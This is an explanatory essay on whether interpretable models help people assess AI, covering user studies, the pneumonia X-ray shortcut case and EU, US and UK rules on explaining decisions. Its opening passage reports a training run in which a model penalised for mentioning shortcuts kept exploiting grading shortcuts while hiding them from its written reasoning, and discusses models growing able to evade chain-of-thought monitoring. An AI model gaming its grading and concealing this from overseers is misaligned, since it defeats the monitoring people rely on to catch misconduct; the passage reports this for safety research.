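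Training can make omissions from a model's written reasoning more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalised shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good grade without properly doing the task. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

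If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the change, although it covers only one pair of runs.

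Keeping such penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models could do little to shape their reasoning on request, which would make it harder for them to hide anything there. By November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that better basic training and some design changes let models do more without writing their steps down, and that later stages of training can give them more control over what they write. The researchers expect reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models which predict text better can also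 do more without written steps, and asks AI companies to publish how the two abilities are related.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence, particularly when it reveals misconduct. If a model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so, its reasoning gives the assessor a strong lead that the output alone might not. A chain of thought that shows no misconduct is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, because the model may have taken the same shortcut without writing about it.

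### Which questions an assessor can answer today

The easiest question for an assessor to answer is what would have changed a decision, because this does not require a readable model. A hospital could delete "chest pain" from a patient's message and see whether the model still advises calling an ambulance. Steerling-8B makes this test somewhat more reliable because it was trained on texts with missing words.

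It is hard to find everything a model relies on. Named concepts, autoencoder patterns and written reasoning all give an assessor things to check, and the assessor can often confirm by intervention that one of them mattered. None of them gives a complete list, because the residual left outside the named concepts, the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the computation missing from the written reasoning could each contain something important that nobody has thought to look for.

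This also limits checks for fairness. Switching off a concept for gender does not prove that the model ignores gender, because "sports" or some other concept may carry the same information. Safer tests, which work equally well on a black box, compare the model's answers to pairs of texts that differ only in the person's gender and measure error rates for each group.

ProtoPNet and Steerling-8B can show exactly how the last step of a particular decision was made. A patient could learn how much "heart symptoms" added to the score, but not how the network decided that the message was about heart symptoms. Only the small sparse models have let researchers trace a decision all the way from input to output, and only for tasks as simple as closing a quotation. They also provide the one clear case here of people predicting a failure from the mechanism. Finding out where a larger model goes wrong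 still takes test cases with known answers.

People can build accurate, transparent models for many tabular datasets, but for images and language they can at best make the final stage of the computation transparent. Rudin can therefore advise a lender to replace its black box with an additive model, but a hospital that uses a language model to read patients' messages has no equally transparent replacement yet.

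## Whether people assess transparent models better

An accurate transparent model helps an assessor only if they can learn something useful by reading it. Researchers have tested this by measuring whether people can predict a model's output, notice its mistakes and make better decisions with its help, and how confident they feel. Noticing mistakes matters most for assessment, but people who predict a model's output well may be no better at noticing its mistakes.

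### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses before each one. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Four groups had help from a linear regression that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all four groups, so only the presentation differed. A fifth group had no model.

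Participants practised on 10 apartments and then went through 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow those predictions any more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model. Following them would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions. Those who saw the short formula said they were slightly more confident in the model, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

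The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula also estimated its price less accurately than those who used the model without seeing it, and the group with no model did best.

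A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. This let the researchers calculate how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as everyone else.

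Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who saw no warning, those shown the formula corrected the model less than those who weren't, as before, but the warning left no significant difference between the two groups.

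The main result held in three of these four large experiments, which is strong evidence that showing people a formula does not by itself help them catch errors. But the "black box" was the same kind of simple regression with its formula hidden, so the experiments do not compare a readable model with a neural network or with a post-hoc explanation. The harm also went away when people received a short warning or made their own estimate first, which suggests it came from how the screen presented the case.

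### Predicting what a model will do

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared readable models with real black boxes. They surveyed 168 people who worked in schools and 168 in real estate. The school models predicted whether a student would fail the final year, and the housing models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one readable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP). Participants predicted each model's output for one case and named the feature that was most important to its predictions overall.

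On average, people did about equally well with both types of model on both tasks, and they rated the readable models more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree picked the feature at the top of the diagram, or one at the end of a branch, as the most important, even though the instructions included the importance of each feature.

Everyone saw those importance figures, including people whose black box came without SHAP, so nobody in the study worked with a model without any explanation. The figures also showed the answer to the question about the most important feature. With 160 answers per group, a difference of less than about ten percentage points would usually not have been statistically significant. Participants also spent only nine or ten minutes on the survey. The study is therefore weak evidence that black boxes are as easy to understand as readable models, and better evidence that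 people need some training to read a tree or a formula, even if they know the field.

Readable models did better in John-Mathews (2021), *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*. It asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group got no explanation, and another got the full points table of a scoring system. The other two groups got explanations of a neural network that was about as accurate as the scoring system. One of these groups saw Shapley values. The other saw counterfactuals that gave the loan amount and the duration at which the network would have approved. Everyone then answered two questions on each of three abilities, so the best possible score for each was 2:

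| Ability tested | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a feature helped or hurt | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Choosing a change that would help | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Predicting the effect of other changes | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values helped people most with the first ability, which they directly address. They hardly helped people choose a useful change, as one would expect from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about what such numbers can reveal. But people who saw Shapley values felt more able to get the loan by changing their request, rating their ability at 4.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.97 for people who had no explanation.

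The counterfactuals covered only the loan's amount and duration. People who saw them became worse at predicting the effects of other features, perhaps because the explanation drew their attention away from those features. They rated their ability to change the outcome as highly as people with the points table did, but scored lower when tested on it.

Some of the right answers were surprising, such as that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. People with the points table could look this up, while the others had to infer it or rely on common sense. This is an advantage of a readable model for a rejected applicant. However, the study used only one loan application, and John-Mathews describes the results as preliminary.

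Readable models also differ in how easy they are to read. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers from 334 people to questions about randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked for a formula's output, and others asked how it behaved as one variable changed. The researchers scored each kind of formula by the share of correct answers, adjusted for how confident people were, and fitted this equation to the scores:

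score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (symbols) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations nested in one another)

Non-arithmetic operations include cosines and square roots. Adding five variables to a sum adds ten symbols, including five plus signs, and lowers the predicted score by 4.5 points. When a square root is put inside a cosine, the nesting alone lowers it by the same amount. The equation accounts for only about half of the variation in scores, but it suggests that a designer who limits only a formula's length may still produce one that few people can follow.

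### Finding planted faults

Predicting a model's output is only a step towards assessing it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing assessment by planting faults in a dataset and checking whether professionals noticed them. They gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from US census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six used a GAM and its curves, and five used a black box of boosted trees with SHAP charts.

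To create one fault, the researchers changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. Analysts sometimes fill in missing values with the average. The model's predictions then jumped at 38. The researchers asked all 11 participants about the relationship between age and income and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but only four noticed a problem. One participant who saw the jump on the GAM's curve said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one participant noticed that the data listed the same kind of government job under three names.

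On average, participants identified two or three of the six issues, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several said they trusted the tools because they were popular and freely available. Users of the readable model, like users of SHAP, over-trusted the charts, meaning they relied on them more than their understanding justified.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. When the names were rearranged, GAM users were also more sceptical of the model.

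This advantage did not carry over to the final decision. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use, and the ratings did not differ significantly between GAM and SHAP or between normal and scrambled charts. No more than 6 per cent could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant.

The survey is good evidence that people find GAM charts easier to read than SHAP charts, though part of the difference may come from how the two packages draw them, and two of the researchers, including Nori, had helped create the GAM software. Their involvement makes their finding that people over-trusted the software more convincing.

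Other experiments suggest that explanations can increase trust even when they contain no information. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a 2019 study in which people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were real or empty. It also cites work in which post-hoc explanations made people more inclined to accept a system's output without checking it, and other work in which explanations made people rely on the system less. Someone's confidence in a model is therefore poor evidence that they have assessed it well.

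### Experts making real decisions

Studies of experts at work have mostly asked whether adding an explanation to a black box improves decisions. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this with Siemens factory workers, who each checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects, and radiologists, who each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a black box's score for each image, from 0 to 100. A randomly assigned group also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

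The heatmap improved the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). The benefit was therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Hatherley and colleagues note that experts who saw heatmaps were more likely to follow the black box when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. They argue from this that an explanation can help doctors without reproducing a model's reasoning.

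This result counts against the view that post-hoc explanations are useless in practice. However, a heatmap also shows people where to look, which helps a factory worker who has about ten seconds per image. It could improve decisions even if it poorly explained how the black box calculated its score. The experiment shows that heatmaps helped people judge individual images, but not that they helped anyone find out what the model relied on.

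The benefit is also inconsistent. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own and 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised this to 88.5 per cent, an increase that was not statistically significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of a wider range of studies, found that showing clinicians explanations or a model's uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

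These experiments with medical staff compare a black box with and without an explanation, so they cannot show whether a readable model would have helped more. Testing that would be hard for X-rays and brain scans, because no fully readable model is as accurate as the black box. It would be easier for loans or for hospital records in a table. For example, researchers could give some loan officers an additive model and others a black box with SHAP, include applications that both models get wrong, and count how many errors each group catches.

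### Whether auditors would do better

Defenders of transparent models can reply that an online worker has only a few minutes to spend, while an auditor has more time, can run tests and is looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that experts might behave differently from the people they tested.

Their own work provides some evidence for this. They designed the apartments with too many bathrooms after seeing from the model's formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Caruana and colleagues' discovery of misleading patterns in the pneumonia data supports the reply in the same way.

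In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This also supports the reply, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and some very experienced participants saw nothing wrong with the scrambled charts.

But the 11 professional data scientists in the same project missed more than half of the planted problems, even though they could explore the data and the model in a working notebook and were asked questions aimed at those problems.

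A more recent study also found no clear benefit from expertise. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to study a model trained on records of *Titanic* passengers, in sessions averaging about 68 minutes. The experts started from their own hypotheses and treated SHAP more cautiously. But they averaged 74.2 per cent on ten questions about the data and the model, while the novices averaged 80.9 per cent. With so few participants, the gap could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to the novices studying every chart while the experts skimmed. All the participants were 30 or younger, so even the experts may have had much less experience than a senior auditor.

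The reply is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from researchers who found faults in models they had built themselves. An outside auditor knows less about the data and may face a company that would prefer to hide the faults. None of these experiments gave professional auditors several days with a model and counted the faults they found.

Even if auditors benefit from a readable model, the people who use it every day may not need to see its formula. An auditor studies the whole model, whereas a loan officer has to spot anything unusual about one applicant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until users ask for them, warning users about unusual cases, and having them make their own estimate before they see the model's. A bank could follow this advice and still give its auditors the complete model.

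## Assessing a model by testing it, and what the law asks for

The case for transparent models rests on the premise that nobody can assess a model without knowing how it turns inputs into outputs. If that is wrong, a hospital with no readable model for X-rays could still assess a black box by testing it. Doctors already rely on many treatments because of their measured effects, even when nobody is sure how they work. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

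Trusting explanations too much has also done harm in medicine. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking out more tissue would keep the cancer from returning. Trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Likewise, a sensible account of how a model works is a poor substitute for measuring how often it is right. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it may miss diagnoses that a more accurate black-box model would have caught.

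### Reliability without understanding

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this idea into a theory they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Doctors can trust its next dose if they have good evidence that the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence:

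- Developers have compared the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- The results do not depend on some unrealistic simplification in the model.
- Similar programs have a record of working.
- Experts in the field have examined the program and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot replace this evidence. They say that making a black box transparent means using a second procedure to describe it. But people cannot fully follow that procedure either, so they have no better reason to trust its description than to trust the black box itself.

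This is a good argument against relying on a post-hoc explanation alone, and Rudin could accept most of it. It does not work against a three-rule list, which a lawyer can read without a second procedure. Durán and Jongsma object that building readable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. That is true only if the readable model is much less accurate, which depends on the task.

They also accept that a reliable result does not determine what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can believe the algorithm, so further tests of its accuracy would not settle their disagreement.

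### What a good test record leaves out

A test record covers only the cases tried. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes on 1,000 test patients, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would make none in 1,000 patients about one time in twenty. Among a million patients, that rate would mean 3,000 dangerous mistakes. The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble those in the test.

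*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where that assumption fails. A toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one postal district, and an algorithm learns to diagnose a more serious cancer when a scan from that district is unclear. This is correct while the factory is running. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm's diagnoses may lead to surgery that patients don't need. Doctors would find this hard to notice, because a patient who recovers after unnecessary surgery looks like one who was treated successfully.

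Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials, and not the four kinds of evidence that Durán and Jongsma list, can expose this overtreatment. Their objection is therefore a reason for better testing, repeated over time, and does not by itself show that anyone must read the model. A readable model would still help. If the district had its own term in an additive model, someone who knew that the factory had closed could remove the term that day, without waiting for a trial.

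They also question the comparison with drugs. Aspirin works the same way every year, while developers may update an algorithm whenever they get new data. A trial of last year's version is weaker evidence about this year's, although developers can reduce this problem by freezing a model after testing it.

People also cannot learn from tests how to combine a model's output with what else they know. Rudin points out that COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting rearrest, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and that judges are supposed to allow for this themselves, which many may not know. A judge who assumes that the score already covers the seriousness of the charge will ignore it, and one who adjusts for a factor already in the score may count it twice. A list of the inputs would prevent both mistakes, even if the formula stayed secret, but knowing how often COMPAS is right would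 not.

A recommendation can also contain value judgements. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that recommends chemotherapy, where neither doctor nor patient can tell whether it prioritises a longer life over less pain. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is offering only one treatment. If the system ranked several treatments and doctors discussed the risks of each, patients could choose according to their own values. This would help patients choose, but the ranking would still depend on some view of what counts as a good outcome, and patients would need to know what that view was.

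*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends readable models against the charge that preferring them in medicine is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. A black box that finds 95 tumours in 100 loses much of its benefit if doctors ignore half of its warnings. However, this is a reason to find out how doctors use each system, and their preferences could change with experience.

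### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

People can't fully explain their own decisions either, as Lipton noted of judges. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence of how opaque human decisions are and argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons, and a higher court considers whether they are good.

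Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to work in the same way. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", explaining behaviour by aims and beliefs instead of inner mechanism. A bank could say that its system refused a loan because the applicant's debts were high for their income, without describing the model's weights. They conclude that some proposed rules on explainable AI require more than is necessary or helpful.

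There is some evidence for the double standard. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

A double standard may be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want more transparent AI. Hill rejects the second premise.

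There are good reasons to reject the argument that opaque models are acceptable because people are opaque too. A prejudiced loan officer affects the customers of one branch, but a bank's model may make the same mistake about every customer in the country. Designers can also choose to build a more readable model, which they can't do with a human judge. If a more transparent option is available and has few drawbacks, human opacity is no reason to turn it down.

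Explanations by aims and beliefs also help least when a machine goes wrong for a technical reason. If a network flagged an X-ray because of the type of machine that took it, saying that the network "saw signs of pneumonia" would not reveal the error. In a later paper, Zerilli discusses when explanations have to go deeper.

Still, the comparison with judges weakens the claim that people are owed a full account of how a model works. A refused borrower can reasonably ask for true reasons in ordinary language, and a readable model is one way to supply them. The case for insisting on a readable model is weaker when a tested counterfactual can explain a refusal based on a black box. A reliable test record does not supply reasons for a refusal. Telling a borrower that the bank's model is right about 92 per cent of applicants gives them no way to show that it was wrong about them.

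### The X-ray network

The network that Rudin describes as having picked up on the word "portable" comes from a study that shows how testing can fail and how it can succeed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on images from Mount Sinai, one on images from the NIH and one on both, then tested each on new images. The table gives the AUCs. The last row is for a trivial model that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients only by how common pneumonia is at their hospital.

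| Trained on | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at NIH | Both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | – | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital's pneumonia rate only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

The network achieved a high AUC, 0.931, on patients it had never seen, but the hospital an image came from was itself a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. About 91 per cent of the images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of those without it came from the NIH. If someone picks one image with pneumonia and one without at random, there is a 73 per cent chance that the hospital alone ranks them correctly. In another 25 per cent of pairs, both images come from the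 same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. Knowing only the hospital therefore gives an AUC of about 0.86.

A network could use this because it could tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent while changing how the cases were divided between the two. A network trained on a set where pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital did better on new patients from those hospitals than a network trained on equal rates. It had no such advantage on patients from Indiana. Because the sets differed only in how the cases were divided, this is strong evidence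 that the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

The same thing could happen inside one hospital. Mount Sinai took most of its X-rays with portable machines, which hospitals use mainly for patients too ill to move. Zech and colleagues found that a network could also identify the department an image came from. If sicker patients are on the wards, a network can raise its score by recognising the ward's equipment. Testing it on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal this, because those patients are divided between the departments in the same way.

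### What would have caught the fault

Rudin goes too far in saying that the problem would never have gone unnoticed if the researchers had used a readable model, or even an explained one. The researchers did notice it, and nobody has a fully readable model that detects pneumonia in X-rays as well as a deep network. A network with named concepts, such as fluid in the lungs, might have made the shortcut harder to use. But scores labelled with medical concepts could still have leaked information about the hospital.

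An explanation might have helped. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 squares and mapped which ones helped identify the hospital. The marks that staff place on an X-ray to show the patient's left or right side were particularly informative. A radiologist who saw a pneumonia network highlight such a mark would know something was wrong. But many other squares also contributed, and the researchers needed an extra calculation to make the marks stand out. A map that highlighted large parts of the chest would have looked reassuring.

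Data from another hospital revealed the fault, since the AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. But the result depends on which hospital the tester chooses. The network trained at the NIH did about as well in Indiana (AUC 0.725) as at home (0.750), and only the test at Mount Sinai showed a significant fall. Indiana also had just 39 images with pneumonia, so a test there could easily miss a moderate fault. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital shows that something is wrong, but finding the cause takes further work.

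Scoring the two original hospitals separately would have required no new data. The network trained on both had an AUC of 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients, far below the 0.931 for the two together. Recognising the hospital cannot help the network rank two patients from the same one, so scoring them separately removes the shortcut's effect. But the tester has to think of dividing the patients by hospital, and would have to divide them again by department to find the shortcut involving the wards.

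Other researchers have found similar failures. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* trained networks on one collection of X-rays and tested them on another. Overall accuracy was below 75 per cent. In one test, a network reached a sensitivity of 0.96 but a specificity of 0.00, so it labelled almost every healthy person as having COVID-19. One would expect this if the network had learned to recognise where the images came from.

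The X-ray case is therefore evidence against relying on a single good test result, but testing can still find faults in a model that people can't read. Tests exposed the fault and its cause because the researchers already suspected that hospitals might differ and chose their tests accordingly. A readable model may reveal a fault that nobody suspects, as the pneumonia graphs did, and no list of tests is guaranteed to find such a fault.

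### What auditors can do with different kinds of access

Zech and colleagues had their own network and all its data. An outside auditor may have access to much less, which limits the tests they can run.

With query access, an auditor can submit cases and see the results. For the X-ray network, they could cover the marks in the corner and check whether the diagnosis changed. If they had images with confirmed diagnoses, they could also measure error rates for men and women, or for each hospital. They could not try every possible input. A model with 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion, and submitting them all at 1,000 queries a second would take 35 years.

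Partial access, as Casper and colleagues use the term, adds information such as the probability behind each output. This reveals effects too small to change the output itself. Suppose the network reports pneumonia whenever the probability it calculates is above 50 per cent, and covering a mark lowers that probability from 90 to 60 per cent. An auditor who sees only the diagnosis will conclude that the mark makes no difference, but the probabilities show that it matters a great deal and could change the diagnosis of a borderline patient.

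An auditor with full access to the weights can compute heatmaps from the network's internal numbers, search efficiently for small changes that flip a decision, and test how retraining changes the model. Companies worry that such access would expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that legal, physical and technical safeguards, such as having auditors work on the company's premises, can reduce the risk.

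Training records may be more useful than weights. Pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common in one hospital's images as in the other's, and anyone who saw this would have had reason to suspect a shortcut before running the network. The experiment with altered pneumonia rates also needed the training images, so an auditor with only the weights could not have repeated it.

Auditors also need records of past decisions. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this record-keeping traceability and treats it as a requirement for any later audit, because nobody can compute an explanation for a decision if the necessary data is missing. A bank that retrains its model every month and deletes the old versions may be unable to explain a refusal from last spring, even if every version was a simple scoring table. Mittelstadt adds that regulators may still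 need readable models or explanations of particular decisions to audit a system effectively.

Even full access does not make a black box readable. Zech and colleagues had every weight and could retrain their networks as they liked, but they reported as their main limitation that they could not fully assess what other factors contributed to the differences between hospitals. Someone with full access to a short rule list could see every factor the model uses, although they would still need data to find out whether those factors were misleading.

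### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. Rudin objects that the law requires only an explanation, not a readable model, and that it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful.

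In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice answered part of this objection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough, but a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

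The ruling supports Rudin in requiring an explanation to describe what the company actually did, so a plausible story based on a second model could fall short. It goes against her in suggesting something close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce for a black box by changing the inputs and running it again. Publishing the model is also not enough by itself. A five-line scoring table could probably form part of a good explanation, but an additive model with 4,000 terms would be the sort of formula that the court thought unhelpful to a customer.

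Companies often refuse to give details because of trade secrets. The court did not let them decide for themselves whether that justifies a refusal. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other articles require technical documentation, automatic logs and an appropriate level of accuracy.

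None of these articles requires a model to be readable. June 2023 amendments to Article 13, quoted in *Explainable AI Policy* (Witzel, Gonnet and Snider, 2024), would have gone further by requiring developers to use "all technical means available" to make the output interpretable. The final article dropped that phrase and returned to wording close to the original 2021 proposal. Witzel and colleagues argue that policymakers seldom distinguish between models that are explainable by design and models explained afterwards, and that they should. All three work for a company that develops explainable models, so they would benefit from rules that made this distinction, but their description fits the final text of the Act.

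Under the original Act, both articles would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying Article 13, along with the other requirements for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Some lawyers would keep the rules that already apply to officials when public authorities use algorithms to make decisions. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, argues that an agency should have to explain a decision in ordinary language however it reached it, and that requiring algorithmic transparency would be misguided. The agency would remain fully responsible and could not blame the software. This is the legal counterpart of Zerilli and colleagues' position. The approach protects an individual who can appeal, but does less for an auditor checking whether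 the system treats a whole group badly.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has a narrower rule that fits credit scoring well. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Saying the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

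A lender with a readable scoring table can find the reasons by seeing where the applicant lost points, but a lender with a black box has to estimate them, for example with Shapley values, and different methods may produce different reasons. The rule requires the reasons to be accurate, but an applicant is unlikely to discover that "too many recent enquiries" appeared in the letter only because the lender preferred one method to another. Even an accurate list might not help the applicant get credit next time, because the lender does not have to state how much any factor would need to change.

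### British guidance on choosing a model

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, comes closest to recommending readable models. Its *Task 3*, part of its guidance on explaining decisions made with AI, tells organisations to prefer techniques that are as interpretable as possible, where this suits the application. It warns that starting with a black box may make a project less efficient, because readable models that perform very well may be available and don't need extra tools to explain them.

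The advice depends on the type of data. When a model uses social or demographic data, where discrimination is a particular risk, organisations should prioritise a readable model and avoid black boxes. The same applies to unusual data about people, such as phone motion-sensor readings or social media posts. If a lender includes GPS locations in a credit score, it has to record what it expects those locations to show about the borrower. More complex models may be appropriate for biological or physical data, such as when scientists predict protein structures.

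The guidance also accounts for differences in professional standards. Lending has strict rules on justifying decisions, which largely call for transparent models, while medicine has strict safety rules, which largely call for extensive testing. This is a sensible compromise between Rudin and the defenders of reliability, though hospital data does not clearly belong to either category. For example, a model that predicts pneumonia deaths may use both blood tests and age. Under the guidance, organisations using such a mix of data should consider both bias and safety.

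The ICO still allows black-box models. An organisation should first consider the risks, check that it has the resources to use the model responsibly, and record why it chose the model. It should also have explanation tools that are good enough for the purpose, and tell staff and the people affected that these tools do not give a full picture of the model. These are recommendations, and a company that follows them all can still use a neural network to decide who gets a loan.

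### Rudin's two proposals

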